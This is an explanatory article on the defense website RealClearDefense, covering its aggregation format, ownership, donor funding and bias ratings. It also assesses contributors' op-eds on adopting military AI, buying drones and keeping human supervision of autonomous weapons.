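# RealClearDefense: how the site works, where it leans, and what it publishes on military AI

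## What RealClearDefense is and how an article reaches its readers

RealClearDefense is an American website about the military, intelligence and veterans' issues. It is mainly an aggregator. Its editors select articles from other outlets and link to them, usually by headline, author and outlet. It also publishes op-eds, which are signed opinion articles by outside writers. RealClear Media Group launched the site in 2013 as one of a group of topic sites around RealClearPolitics, a political news site best known for its election polling averages.

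Its contributors write about military AI, among other subjects, meaning AI that armed forces use for anything from logistics and planning to finding targets and steering weapons. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and refers to a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software that schedules truck repairs for an army is military AI but not a weapon. A drone doesn't count as an autonomous weapon if a pilot flies it into its target by video link.

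RealClearDefense does not necessarily endorse the articles it links to or publishes. Its editors link to pieces they think are worth reading, and they also accept and publish op-eds, which express their authors' views. The site takes an editorial position only when its editors state a view in its name.

### Owners and editors

John McIntyre, a former options trader, and Tom Bevan, who had worked in advertising, founded RealClearPolitics in 2000. At first, both men started work at four in the morning and read articles from more than fifty sources to choose what to post, an approach they called "intelligent aggregation". They later took the same approach with sites on markets and sports in 2007, world affairs in 2008, science and religion in 2010, history in 2012 and defense in 2013.

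By then the founders no longer held a majority. Forbes Media, the parent of Forbes magazine, announced on 7 November 2007 that it had acquired 51% of RealClearPolitics for an undisclosed amount (Roush, 2007, *Forbes acquires 51% of political site*). McIntyre and Bevan were expected to stay on as leaders, according to MediaPost's *Forbes Media Acquires Majority Stake in RealClearPolitics.com*. Forbes still had its stake when RealClearDefense opened.

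In May 2015, Real Clear Investors, already a co-owner, and Crest Media bought the remaining stake in RealClearPolitics. Crest Media, founded by the businessman Jamal Daniel, also owns Al-Monitor, a news site on the Middle East. PR Newswire's *Crest Media And Real Clear Investors Buy Remaining Stake In RealClearPolitics* (2015) names McIntyre, Bevan and Anand Ramanujan as the co-owners running the business and includes RealClearDefense among twelve other RealClear sites. The partners planned to use Al-Monitor's stories to strengthen Middle East coverage on the politics, world and energy sites, but did not mention the defense site in that plan.

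RealClearFoundation, a nonprofit that operates alongside the company, takes tax-deductible donations and runs the reprint service. The two share people, including David DesRosiers, who was the foundation's president when the service began. The Spectator's contributor note, *David DesRosiers*, lists him as publisher of RealClearMedia and president of the RealClear Media Fund. Critics and the company disagree about how donations affect the coverage.

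Dustin Walker, the founding editor of RealClearDefense, came from Republican politics. According to *Dustin Walker*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he had worked in communications for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and for the House Armed Services Committee. He left RealClearDefense in 2015 to join the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he was communications director and later worked on oversight of the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

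A later editor, David P. Craig, came from the military. The author's note *David P. Craig* in Small Wars Journal, an online journal about irregular warfare, identifies him as the editor of RealClearDefense and a Marine Corps veteran with three tours in Iraq and a year in Afghanistan. The note accompanies a December 2023 review, so Craig probably held the post around then, but it does not show when he took over or whether he is still the editor in December 2026.

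### Links to other outlets

According to RealClear's fundraising page, *Support Honesty, Accuracy, and Viewpoint Diversity in the Media*, editors in each subject area choose articles by getting up early and searching the internet for the day's essential news, analysis and commentary. The company calls the resulting lists "the product of human judgment, not algorithms." This description covers all the RealClear sites and gives no criteria for what makes an article essential.

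The University of North Texas library has archived RealClearDefense's front page for Thursday, 30 October 2014. Each entry is a single line with a headline, nearly always an author, and the name of the outlet. Clicking it takes the reader to the outlet's own site. The page looks hastily typed. Outlet names are cut to "WT" or "WOTR" where space is short, and one headline mistakenly has "It's" for "Its" in saying that the Republican Party is getting "It's Groove Back".

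The page opened with a list of ten links for Thursday, followed by a "Morning Edition" of twelve more. Under these came a row of links about the coming elections in seven states. Then there were three standing sections with five links apiece:

- "Hometown Defense" gathered local newspaper stories about bases and jobs, such as the Fresno Bee on F-35 fighters coming to Lemoore.
- "Research & Analysis" linked to think tanks. Two of the five papers came from one of them, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.
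- "Speeches, Transcripts, & Documents" linked to remarks by President Obama, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and Hagel's deputy, Robert Work.

Below that, the lists from Wednesday (14 links) and Tuesday (25 links, in morning and afternoon batches) were still up. The three days had 61 links in total, not counting the election row and the standing sections.

Only one of the 61 links led to the site's own work, an article by Evan B. Montgomery on Taiwan's plans for submarines, in Tuesday's morning list. Another led to the sister site RealClearWorld. Neither was among Thursday's 22 links. About 98% of the links that week led to work published elsewhere, so the views on RealClearDefense's front page were almost always other people's.

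The outlets ranged from Vox and The New Republic on the left to The Weekly Standard and The Washington Times on the right. They also included The New York Times, The Washington Post, a post on Medium and a personal blog called XX Committee. Specialist publications supplied a large part of the lists. War Is Boring, a blog about military affairs, had six links, and The National Interest, a foreign-policy magazine, had five. The Atlantic, the online magazine War on the Rocks and the U.S. Naval Institute had four each. These five outlets account for 23 of the 61 links.

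The editors also put writers with opposing views next to each other. On Tuesday afternoon, a Vox piece on the decline of the anti-war right appeared directly above one from The Weekly Standard on Rand Paul's "contradictory" foreign policy. That morning's list had Trita Parsi, a supporter of diplomacy with Iran, writing for Reuters on how hawks planned to kill Obama's nuclear deal. Two lines down, Jennifer Rubin, then a conservative columnist at The Washington Post, asked whether a deal had stalled. No single editorial position would cover both. A much longer run of such choices could still show a consistent tilt, even if the editors didn't agree with any particular article. None of the 61 headlines mentioned artificial intelligence.

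The format gives authors' names but not their backgrounds. A line credited to "Stephen Hadley, SMH" shows that The Sydney Morning Herald ran the piece, but not that Hadley had been George W. Bush's national security adviser. News reports and opinion columns also look the same. In the oddest case, the "Hometown Defense" section linked to an Idaho Statesman article on Idaho and the Air Force by Dustin Walker, RealClearDefense's own editor, and credited it with only his name and the newspaper's. Even that article was not an editorial position, since Walker had published it under his own name elsewhere.

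The RealClear sites still used the same three-part line in 2026. RealClearWorld's *June 13, 2026 Archives* (2026) lists "The Case Against Another Iran Deal" by Stephen D. Cook, credited to RealClearDefense, between Hal Brands of Bloomberg on Ukraine and Aaron Blake of CNN on Iran. Readers of a sister site can therefore see an article from the defense site presented just like a link to Bloomberg or CNN. The parent site has since moved to a roomier layout. On RealClearPolitics' *Foreign Policy & National Security* page in November 2026, a Wall Street Journal column by Bernard-Henri Lévy appears with his name, the newspaper's name, the headline and a button reading "Read it on Wall Street Journal", which leads to the Journal's website.

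The outlet named beside the author shows where an article comes from more reliably than the web address does. RealClearWorld's entry for the Bloomberg column has a realclearworld.com address, and RealClearDefense has its own page for an article by Gabriela Bernal that it credits to The Interpreter, a magazine published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

### The site's own op-eds

RealClearDefense seems to feature more of its own articles now than in 2014, when the Montgomery article was the only one in the front-page tally. *Europe's Rearmament Paradox*, an op-ed by Daniel Darling from 14 November 2026, comes with a box of four related pieces on Europe, three of which carry the site's own name. The box draws on a single topic page, so it is not comparable with the front-page tally, but it suggests that a reader who arrives through a search engine or a shared link may now see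 mostly op-eds that the site published itself.

Darling's article also shows what the site tells readers about an author. He argues that some of the money from Europe's surge in defense spending goes abroad because 27 national budgets and a patchwork of national arms industries make joint buying hard. According to the short biography published with his byline, he directs military and defense markets at Forecast International, where he oversees a team of analysts, and has written market reports on several regions for nearly two decades. The biography does not mention who buys the reports.

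Readers who skim the headlines can mistake a contributor's opinion for the site's own. RealClearDefense's *This is Secretary Hegseth's Best Idea* (2026), from October, is one contributor's opinion, though its title could pass for the site's verdict on the defense secretary. The first sentence makes the personal view clear with "For years, I have advocated" testing the command abilities of colonels and Navy captains who hope to become generals and admirals.

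RealClearDefense's menu lists two pages for would-be authors, "Write for RCD" and "Submissions". The closest guide to what its editors are likely to want is the submissions text shared word for word by two sister sites, RealClearPolitics and RealClearInvestigations. Both invite op-eds, reporting, analysis and commentary of at least 600 words. Authors email the piece and say whether it has appeared elsewhere. If they hear nothing within three business days, they may offer it to other publications. RealClearDefense's own requirements may differ.

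The shared text sets no requirements for rank, expertise or employment, so anyone may submit an article. The company asks about earlier publication but doesn't rule it out, which makes sense because it grew by featuring other outlets' articles. The text doesn't mention conflicts of interest. By contrast, the Washington Examiner (2026), a conservative news outlet, requires authors to prove their identity, confirm that the piece is exclusive and disclose any conflicts.

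The gap matters more in defense than in most fields because many experts work for companies, institutes or military services with a stake in the subject. Editors at RealClearDefense may well ask about such ties in private. If they don't, readers depend on what the author chose to include in the biography beside the byline.

### Reprints through RealClearWire

Syndication means letting other outlets republish an article, free or for a fee, with credit to the first publisher. RealClearFoundation launched its syndication service, RealClearWire, in 2020. It asks the public for donations instead of charging papers to reprint articles. Sanchez (2020), then the foundation's syndication director, presented the service in *How RealClearWire Is Partnering With Local News Outlets* as help for the local press in the United States, which had shrunk from almost 9,000 newspapers in 2004 to 7,100 in 2018.

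He says the material on offer includes White House reporting, long investigations, and "news, analysis, and editorials" from across the RealClear sites. He gives Policy, Markets, Energy and Education as examples but does not mention Defense, which is also a RealClear site. He seems to use "editorials" loosely to mean opinion articles in general. A local editor who took the word literally would mistake a contributor's op-ed for the company's own view.

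RealClearWire reaches local papers largely through TownNews, whose software runs the websites of more than 2,000 local news organizations. The foundation feeds articles into TownNews's content exchange, and any of those organizations can republish them at no extra charge. Editors can choose articles individually or set the system to republish them automatically, in which case an article can appear under a local paper's name without anyone there having chosen it.

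RealClearWire asks outlets that reprint its articles to credit a publisher. In its listing for a series of debates, it asks them to credit RealClearWire and to run each set of essays as one posting. For a July 2024 article by Guy Shepherd, it asks them to credit The Blaze, a conservative outlet that published the piece first, so a paper that followed the instruction would print an article it got from RealClear without mentioning RealClear. Neither request covers the author's employer or biography, so readers see these only if the reprinting outlet chooses to copy them.

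The Highland County Press, an Ohio newspaper, lists fourteen RealClearWire articles from around the spring of 2023 without naming any author. Each teaser has a headline and a few opening lines. "The energy transition is a delusion" appears without attribution, in the same format as a story on special counsel John Durham's report. The byline may well appear once a reader clicks through. None of the fourteen is a defense article, so they are evidence about the wire service and not about RealClearDefense's op-eds in particular. The teasers also show that the wire's public listing is incomplete, because it has nothing from 2023.

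Articles from RealClearDefense also reach readers through channels unrelated to RealClearWire, some of which include the author's background. On 11 November 2026 the site published an op-ed by Steve Ferenzi calling for a "data logistics discipline" in the Army. Two days later the Military Writers Guild (2026) listed it in *Member Submissions* with a link, a note that RealClearDefense had published it first, and a description of Ferenzi as a retired Army strategist and Special Forces officer who had recently planned strategic communications. This background can help readers weigh his argument about how the Army should organize itself. Other relistings give less information. Small Wars Journal's *Real Clear Defense*, an archive page, shows nine posts from 19 March to 1 April 2020, each with only a headline and the time of posting.

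Authors' employers also list the op-eds on their own sites. In April 2024 the Lexington Institute, a think tank that writes about defense and regulation, posted an article by its employee Daniel Gouré on the need for more and better tanks in Eastern Europe, tagged "From RealClearDefense". A week later it posted another, "Poland Needs A Lot More Abrams Tanks, Fast", by Rebecca Grant. The two look like parts of one campaign on the institute's site, but someone who read only the first, on RealClearDefense, would have had no way to see that.

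## The site's political slant and who pays for it

Slant means a consistent political tilt in what a publication selects, commissions or gives prominence. Journalists and media-rating services have long examined RealClearPolitics for slant, and most see some lean to the right, but few have examined RealClearDefense. Although the two sites share owners and a format, RealClearDefense has its own editor and covers a different subject, so a tilt in RealClearPolitics' election coverage may not carry over to it.

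### The RealClear group

The founders were open about their politics. In a 2003 interview with the conservative magazine Human Events, quoted in AllSides' *RealClearPolitics*, Tom Bevan spoke of a frustration "all conservatives have" with media bias. He also said the site posted a variety of opinions. In 2008, The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times each described RealClearPolitics or its polling figures as nonpartisan.

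The Times had changed its view by 17 November 2020, two weeks after the presidential election. Its reporter Jeremy W. Peters, who had interviewed current and former staff and reviewed the site's coverage and the group's tax filings, described "a rightward, aggressively pro-Trump turn" over four years. According to the extracts in Political Wire's *How a Popular Political Site Made a Sharp Right Turn* (2020), the shift began in late 2017, when the company suddenly laid off most of its straight-news reporters covering Congress, the White House and national politics. Donations to the group's nonprofit rose sharply over the same four years, and much of the money came through two entities that let wealthy conservatives give anonymously. Peters also wrote that for days after the election, RealClearPolitics most prominently featured stories suggesting that Trump could still win. But several journalists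 told him that the founders had never pressed them to bias a story.

Carl Cannon, the executive editor of RealClearPolitics, disputed this in an April 2024 article. He wrote that the front page had carried 374 articles between the election and the Times report, including 16 from the Times itself. He contrasted that total with two articles that held out hope of a Trump win. He said he had asked both conservative and liberal donors for money and that none of them was "buying coverage". The Times had also criticized the site's polling averages for relying on polls that favored Trump. Cannon answered that the averages had overstated Joe Biden's lead by 1.47 points across seven battleground states, while the Times' own polls had overstated it by 4.87.

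Cannon's polling figures are a good answer to the complaint about polls. His article count is a weaker answer to the complaint about top billing, because two articles out of 374 can still dominate a front page if editors keep them at the top. The Spectator's gossip columnist, Cockburn, also defended the site. He argued in *In defense of RealClearPolitics* that "posting a conservative article is not a crime", which is true but doesn't address whether the mix had changed. The magazine isn't quite neutral, since David DesRosiers, the president of RealClearFoundation, contributes to it.

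AllSides, which rates the political bias of news outlets, classified 622 articles on the RealClearPolitics homepage in January 2023 and found that 32% came from outlets on the left and 35% from outlets on the right. *RealClearPolitics Bias* (Ashcraft, 2026) reports that among 315 articles in July 2025, 34% came from the left and 43% from the right. Most other aggregators that AllSides has studied favor the left.

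AllSides rates the links on RealClearPolitics separately from the site's own articles. *RealClearPolitics (Aggregator)* rates the links Center, with a score of 0.17, where zero is the middle, and high confidence. AllSides rates the site's own articles Lean Right, with a score of 1.45 and low confidence. A six-person panel that read those articles in February 2025 noted sensationalism and opinions stated as fact.

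The group has also published material well to the right of anything on that page. In October 2019 Kevin Poulsen and Maxwell Tani of The Daily Beast revealed that the company was behind "Conservative Country", a Facebook page created in 2014 that did not disclose its owner. Political Wire's *Secret Far-Right Site Linked to RealClearPolitics* (2019) summarized their article on 7 October 2019, and Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, listed it the next day, although some references date it to 2024. The page had about 796,000 followers, according to Gizmodo Australia, and posted memes about killing Muslims at prayer, racial stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

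Anand Ramanujan, the company's technology chief and co-owner, answered that RealClear had created a website affiliated with the page "to understand the flow of traffic from social media". That could explain why a media company would want such a page, but not why the company kept its name off the page for five years or why it chose that content. None of the reports connects RealClearDefense or its editors with the page.

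The Times' accusation, as worded, includes the defense site, since Peters wrote of "Real Clear Politics and its affiliated websites", as quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020). But the layoffs he described affected reporters who covered domestic politics, and the post-election stories ran on RealClearPolitics, so neither is evidence about what the defense editors chose.

### RealClearFoundation's money

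RealClearFoundation stresses balance in its public statements. RealClearPolicy's *Honest. Independent. Tax-Deductible* tells readers they won't find opposing sides represented as fairly anywhere else. In its tax filing, the foundation says its purpose is to pay for news aggregation, responsible journalism and educational programs.

The foundation spent $10.4 million in the year to March 2025 and had revenue of $7.4 million, down from $13.5 million a year earlier, according to the filing Siviq reproduces. Contributions had risen from $3.7 million in the year to March 2022 to $13.3 million in the year to March 2024. That peak came well after the Times drew attention to the foundation's donors.

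The foundation's largest grant, $3.65 million, went to Real Clear Holdings LLC, in which Forbes once held a majority stake. Another $1 million went to the film company Palladium Pictures. The foundation has three board members, and its treasurer, John McIntyre, is also the chief executive of Real Clear Holdings. The foundation reported on the form that it had no conflict-of-interest policy. The filing is public, but the arrangement means that tax-deductible donations supply a good part of the money behind a commercial news company.

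The public copy of the filing omits donors' names. Many of them are nevertheless traceable, because American foundations must list the grants they make in their own filings. Grantable's *Real Clear Foundation* adds these up to $27.7 million from 42 funders between 2020 and 2025:

| Funder | Total given |
|---|---|
| DonorsTrust | $17.3 million |
| Thomas W. Smith Foundation | $1.95 million |
| Sarah Scaife Foundation | $1.3 million |
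| Searle Freedom Trust | $1.3 million |
| Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation | $0.95 million |
| Allegheny Foundation | $0.85 million |

These six gave more than 85% of the total, and all six back conservative or libertarian causes. DonorsTrust alone gave over 60%. It is a donor-advised fund: people pay money in and recommend where it should go, but only the fund's name appears in the public record. It fits the Times' description of an entity that lets wealthy conservatives give anonymously. Cannon may well have asked liberals for money too, but the largest grants on record came from the right.

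The donations give the company a reason to keep conservative donors happy, but they don't prove that the money changed the coverage. Donors could have given because they already liked the coverage. Outsiders can't check what passes between an anonymous donor and an editor.

No grant on the available lists is for defense coverage. Grantable counts 122 grants and itemizes the latest 30, most of which are for general operations. The others include $2.5 million from DonorsTrust "for Real Clear Politics", $300,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation for RealClearInvestigations and the reprint service, and $50,000 from the Achelis & Bodman Foundation for "energy realism". Granted AI's *Real Clear Foundation*, which covers some of the older grants, also lists grants for school-choice reporting and investigative journalism. The Scaife foundation is the funder most likely to support defense coverage,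 since its aims include "a strong national defense", according to Granted AI's *Sarah Scaife Foundation Inc*, but it earmarked its grants for other RealClear work.

Money for general operations can still fund RealClearDefense. The foundation doesn't report how Real Clear Holdings divides the $3.65 million among the sites, so the defense site's share could be anything from nothing to a large part of its budget.

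### Ratings of RealClearDefense

Two services have rated RealClearDefense itself, and they disagree. Media Bias/Fact Check calls it "Right-Center" and says it has a "Pro-Trump stance". Ad Fontes Media's *RealClearDefense Bias and Reliability* puts it in the "Middle". AllSides has rated other defense publications, including Air & Space Forces Magazine, but apparently not this one.

The two services probably disagree partly because they rated different material. Media Bias/Fact Check bases its verdict on "story selection", which mostly means the links. Ad Fontes scores individual pieces for their language, political position and headline, and the titles in its sample look mainly like the site's own op-eds and book reviews. Neither service rates RealClearDefense's links and articles separately, as AllSides did for RealClearPolitics, which got a different rating for each. A score based on links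 to outlets such as Reuters and Military.com is a poor guide to whether a particular op-ed leans right.

The Media Bias/Fact Check profile has other weaknesses. It dates the site's launch to 2016, but the University of North Texas holds a copy of the front page from 2014. It attributes RealClear's funding to subscriptions and advertising and omits the foundation. It rates the site "Mostly Factual" instead of "High" because some outlets the site links to, such as Fox News, have failed fact checks. That standard would count against any aggregator that links to a wide range of outlets.

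The profile's examples don't support the "Pro-Trump" label either. It cites two headlines as emotionally loaded. One is a question about whether H. R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, is "the New Mr. X", an allusion to the diplomat George Kennan, who set out the Cold War policy of containment under the pseudonym "X". The other is "Why Retribution Against China for COVID-19 Harms U.S. Interests", a case against punishing China at a time when Trump was blaming it for the pandemic.

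Ad Fontes is more open about its method. Three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, score each piece for bias from −42 (left) to +42 (right) and for reliability from 0 to 64. RealClearDefense gets 5.83 for bias and 40.31 for reliability, and Ad Fontes considers reliability scores above 36 generally good. Ad Fontes Media's *Defense News Bias and Reliability* gives the trade publication Defense News 2.60 for bias and 44.67 for reliability. Defense News publishes mostly news reports, so some gap in reliability is to be expected.

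The Ad Fontes page also lists scores for a small sample of 17 recent items from RealClearDefense, which lean mildly right on average. Nine score to the right of zero, seven at zero and one to the left. Their average is about 3.1, which is lower than the site's overall score, perhaps because Ad Fontes weights the scores or includes older pieces. Three of the items at zero have the titles of books, including one on the 1919 Tour de France, and leaving those three out raises the average only to 3.8.

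Ground News' *News from RealClearDefense* labels the site "Lean Right" by combining the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes, so it is not an independent third rating. It lists Ad Fontes' rating as "Lean Right", but Ad Fontes rates the site "Middle" on its own page. Ground News may be sorting the same score into its own categories.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on RealClearPolitics. Nobody seems to have counted RealClearDefense's links by outlet and published the results, as AllSides did twice for the parent site. The front page from October 2014 ranged from Vox to The Weekly Standard, but it covers only three days and predates the turn the Times described.

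### Party slant and hawkishness

Hawkishness is different from party slant, though readers may also take a site for right-wing because its authors want a bigger navy. Hawkish writers favor more military strength and are readier to threaten or use it. In American politics, hawkish views often go with support for Republicans, but plenty of Democrats are hawks, and Republicans such as Senator Rand Paul have opposed military interventions. Military aid to Ukraine has split the Republican Party, so an op-ed calling for more of it is hawkish but doesn't reliably indicate a party slant.

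The Ad Fontes sample allows a rough test. To judge by their titles, four of the 17 pieces plainly call for more or continued defense effort, and their bias scores differ widely:

- 9.33 for "America's Military Needs a Digital Defense Upgrade"
- 8.33 for "Talk Must Turn Into Action To Combat China's Growing Tech Influence"
- 0.0 for an article on military aid for Ukraine as an answer to Moscow's advantages
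- 0.0 for an article urging the Pentagon to keep countering biological threats

If the analysts had treated hawkishness as conservatism, all four should have scored to the right. "Commercial Products and Services for the Warfighter" got the highest score in the sample, 10.33, and it sounds like an argument about what the Pentagon buys and from whom. So the bias score seems to roughly track party slant, and a site full of hawkish op-eds could still be rated "Middle".

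RealClearDefense may be such a site. None of the 17 titles plainly argues for a smaller military or for staying out of a conflict, though several are too vague to classify. The op-eds by two Lexington Institute writers calling for more tanks in Eastern Europe are also consistent with that. But people who write for a defense website are more likely than most people to think defense deserves more money, and a few titles can't show whether the editors add to that tendency or turn away authors who disagree.

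Another hint comes from an unsigned table titled *realcleardefense.com*, which ranks organizations by how strongly they are associated with the site compared with a baseline. The Hudson Institute, a hawkish think tank, ranks first at 663 times the baseline, and the conservative Heritage Foundation is second at 92 times. The libertarian Cato Institute, which favors small government and opposes most foreign interventions, is at 0.4 times, the same as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. If the site's slant were purely partisan, Cato should rank well above the Center for American Progress, so the ranking fits a hawkish slant better than a partisan one. However, the table doesn't include the method used to measure association, and the nonpartisan RAND Corporation ranks third, so the ranking may only reflect that think tanks with large defense programs appear most often on a defense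 site.

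## What its contributors argue about military AI and autonomous weapons

Most of the military AI op-eds traceable to RealClear's defense coverage urge the United States to move faster. One argues for keeping people in charge of autonomous weapons. No op-ed by RealClearDefense's contributors was found on a treaty on such weapons or on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, though some may exist.

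Search engines index RealClearDefense poorly, so the most practical way to find its op-eds is through reprints and the authors' own pages. Four from 2025 and 2026 turn up that way:

- In Real Clear Wire's *Glimmers of a Drone Solution* (2025), from 5 March, Owen West and Nathan Ecelbarger ask the government to invest in American drone makers alongside private funds. West was an assistant secretary of defense from 2017 to 2019. Ecelbarger, a Marine, is president of the U.S. National Drone Association.
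- Ondrejka (2026), in *In Modern Conflict, Speed Wins. AI Will Help America Win That Race*, argues that the military must master and deploy AI faster than its rivals. Cory Ondrejka is chief technology officer of the software company Onebrief.
- Ferrari and Prochnicki (2026), in *The Pentagon can build killer drones*, urge the Pentagon to speed up. The op-ed came out in August, days after the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, released a report on killer drones by the same two authors.
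- Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, makes the case for human supervision. The byline on the September reprint gives no employer.

RealClearDefense ran Ondrejka's article on 18 February 2026, six days before Onebrief posted it, so it was probably an original op-ed rather than a link. The other three carry only RealClearWire's name. They probably came from RealClearDefense, given their subject, but could have come from another RealClear site or an outside outlet.

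Three of these op-eds argue for haste and one for caution, but the four aren't a random sample, so they can't show how opinion divides among RealClearDefense's contributors. WorldNetDaily, a conservative site, picked two of them for its readers, and Onebrief reposted one by its own executive. Editors and employers may well pass over cautious or technical pieces when they choose what to reprint.

### Ondrejka's case for speed

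Ondrejka starts with a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out how the military should adopt AI. (The Trump administration calls Hegseth the secretary of war and his department the Department of War.) Ondrejka supports Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" with his own thirty years in the technology industry, where he says those who mastered and deployed the new technology fastest won each upheaval. He also gives the Pentagon three tasks.

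Ondrejka wants the military to adopt new AI models quickly while checking that they are safe. Developers improve their models every month or even every week, but he warns that the models behave inconsistently and give attackers many ways in. He argues that the military should avoid locking itself into one company's closed system and stop imposing "unnecessarily restrictive" authorizations to operate, the security approvals a government computer system needs before use. He also asks for a matching investment in monitoring and validating the models. His proposal is more careful than his title suggests, but he doesn't say whether the military should use unvalidated models or fall behind if validating a model takes longer than the wait for the next one.

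Ondrejka also wants the military and software developers to work together to build AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He would begin with the huge amount of text that service members read and write every day. Existing products summarize such text well, he writes, but they are worse at putting it in context and predicting what will matter. He thinks agents could get the right information to the right leader in time if developers worked closely enough with the people who would use them.

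His remaining task is to connect planning software to physical simulations. Some AI researchers think that AI needs a "world model", an internal representation of the physical world. Ondrejka's example of a system without one is a language model that has learned several meanings of "tank" but not that a 60-ton vehicle will sink in a marsh. Until world models mature, he would connect AI agents to detailed simulations of the whole planet. The agents could run a plan thousands of times, testing fuel consumption against terrain, lines of sight against topography and rates of movement against weather. Commanders would then see which versions of the plan worked in the simulations.

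The marsh example is weak because the language models of early 2026 could easily explain why a tank would sink. A better argument for simulation is that explaining why tanks sink is different from calculating whether a particular column can cross particular ground after two days of rain. A plan that fails on a computer also does much less damage than one that fails in the field.

Ondrejka's employer, Onebrief, sells planning software to military staffs, and this recommendation comes close to describing that business. He calls for "integrating a planning platform with a rigorous physics-based simulation". He doesn't mention Onebrief's product in the argument, but the Pentagon would have to buy or build similar software to follow his advice. His call for close collaboration with developers also fits Onebrief's business, though less directly.

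Onebrief's copy gives his job in one line at the end. It is unclear whether RealClearDefense also printed that line, though the site did publish a biography with Daniel Darling's November 2026 op-ed on European rearmament. Even with that line, readers who had never heard of Onebrief wouldn't learn that it sells planning software, so they would have no reason to read the third task as a sales pitch.

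Ondrejka may be right despite his stake in the issue, but he offers little evidence about war. He mentions teams that used AI to build web browsers, an open-source project called OpenClaw that set large numbers of agents to work on personal data, and governments that use AI models for cyber espionage. The first two examples show how fast AI was improving in civilian use, and the third at least involves states using it against each other. He cites no battle, exercise or trial in which the side that adopted AI faster did better.

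### How "speed wins" holds up

In August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a study that is a good test of Ondrejka's slogan. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) examines eight barriers to military AI, using autonomous drones as a case study. Jake Steckler, a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI governance, drew on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, the defense industry and universities.

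Steckler agrees with much of the case for urgency, writing that America's military edge may depend on how fast it builds and adopts new technology. He expects a total war with a power such as China to remove most of the barriers to doing so, because political leaders would fund research, shorten reviews and win support at every rank. But by then it might be too late, since factories, doctrine, training and supply chains take time to change.

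But Steckler also writes that although AI systems have greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, this has brought no strategic success and hasn't changed the nature of how America fights.

Ondrejka uses "speed" to mean both how fast the military adopts new tools and how fast it fights, and the Iranian case counts against only the second. His article is mostly about adoption, but at the end he promises commanders who plan and execute "at superhuman speeds". Adopting tools late could be a disaster even if fighting faster doesn't decide wars. Treating the two as one makes his slogan sound better supported than it is.

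Enthusiasm for new models also won't remove most of the obstacles Steckler describes. He blames decades of military dominance for entrenched habits, slow political and bureaucratic processes and a run-down industrial base. Ondrejka's complaint about approvals addresses some of the bureaucracy, but he says almost nothing about the other obstacles. But he is writing about software, which Steckler accepts is simpler to build and spread than drones. A planning program needs no motors or batteries, though it still has to work with the military's other systems, and staff officers have to want to use it.

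The two articles are closer on testing than their titles suggest. Steckler would modernize testing and oversight but keep them, and he warns that gutting them could endanger soldiers and discourage adoption. Troops will avoid a system they don't trust. Ondrejka's demand for validation fits Steckler's view. Ondrejka's complaint about restrictive approvals may fit it too, depending on which approvals he would remove.

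### Drones

The two op-eds on drones are more about buying and building them than about AI. West and Ecelbarger use the term AI only once, in a quotation from Hegseth, and don't discuss how much autonomy a drone should have, so their support for more drones doesn't imply support for autonomous weapons. Steckler finds that drones still need a good deal of help from their pilots.

Their argument centers on cost. Ukraine was making more than 200,000 drones a month in early 2025, at a median cost below $1,000, while American forces were firing million-dollar missiles at thousand-dollar flying bombs. The Pentagon had tried to respond with Replicator, a program meant to field thousands of autonomous systems. West and Ecelbarger write that it produced very few, at very high cost, and received less than 0.2% of the defense investment budget. They blame both the lack of money and the bureaucracy,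 which a larger budget alone would leave in place.

They propose bringing in private investors and creating a much larger military version of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in start-ups for the American intelligence agencies and reinvests the profits. They also back a bill to push Chinese drones out of the American market, and they suggest that President Trump's proposed sovereign wealth fund could buy stakes in defense companies. They welcome Hegseth's order to study moving 8% of the defense budget to new priorities.

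Steckler agrees with part of this. He would also invest in small, specialized firms and drop failures quickly, though he would include foreign firms. But he points out that mass-producing autonomous drones would require replacements for Chinese components, and those replacements don't exist yet. A ban on Chinese drones might encourage American companies to develop them, as West and Ecelbarger hope, but it could make drones scarcer and more expensive in the meantime.

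Ecelbarger has an interest because the op-ed promotes his association and its contest, the Drone Crucible, in which soldiers and civilians pit their drones against each other. Readers can see this connection because the biography names him as the association's president and the text describes what the association does. Ondrejka's job title does not make such a connection clear.

Ferrari and Prochnicki's report for the American Enterprise Institute identifies a problem that faster buying wouldn't solve, although their headline presents the issue as one of pace. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Killer Drones* (2026), cheap drones force an army to spread out to make its valuable equipment harder to hit. A dispersed army depends more on data links, which the enemy can also attack and which buying more drones wouldn't protect.

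One way to counter jamming is to build drones that need no link to their operator once they are in the air. The enemy would have no link to cut, but the operator couldn't call the drones back. A writer who starts with the problem of jamming can therefore end up arguing for autonomous weapons without intending to.

### Human control and a treaty

Schwencke's op-ed is the only one of the four that is mainly about human control. WorldNetDaily's summary line describes the preference for a human "on the loop" as "more than a normative one", so Schwencke apparently sees practical as well as moral reasons for supervision. The practical reasons could persuade readers who care more about winning than about ethics.

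A weapon with a human in the loop can't attack until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop can attack by itself, though a person watches and can stop it. The second kind is still an autonomous weapon because it needs no further human action to strike, so Schwencke's "tether" seems to limit such weapons rather than ban them. The strength of that limit depends on how much time the supervisor has to step in. One person watching a slow patrol boat can do so, but the same person watching fifty fast drones may be unable to in practice.

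American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and commanders can exercise that judgment in advance. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, about two weeks before WorldNetDaily ran Schwencke's op-ed.

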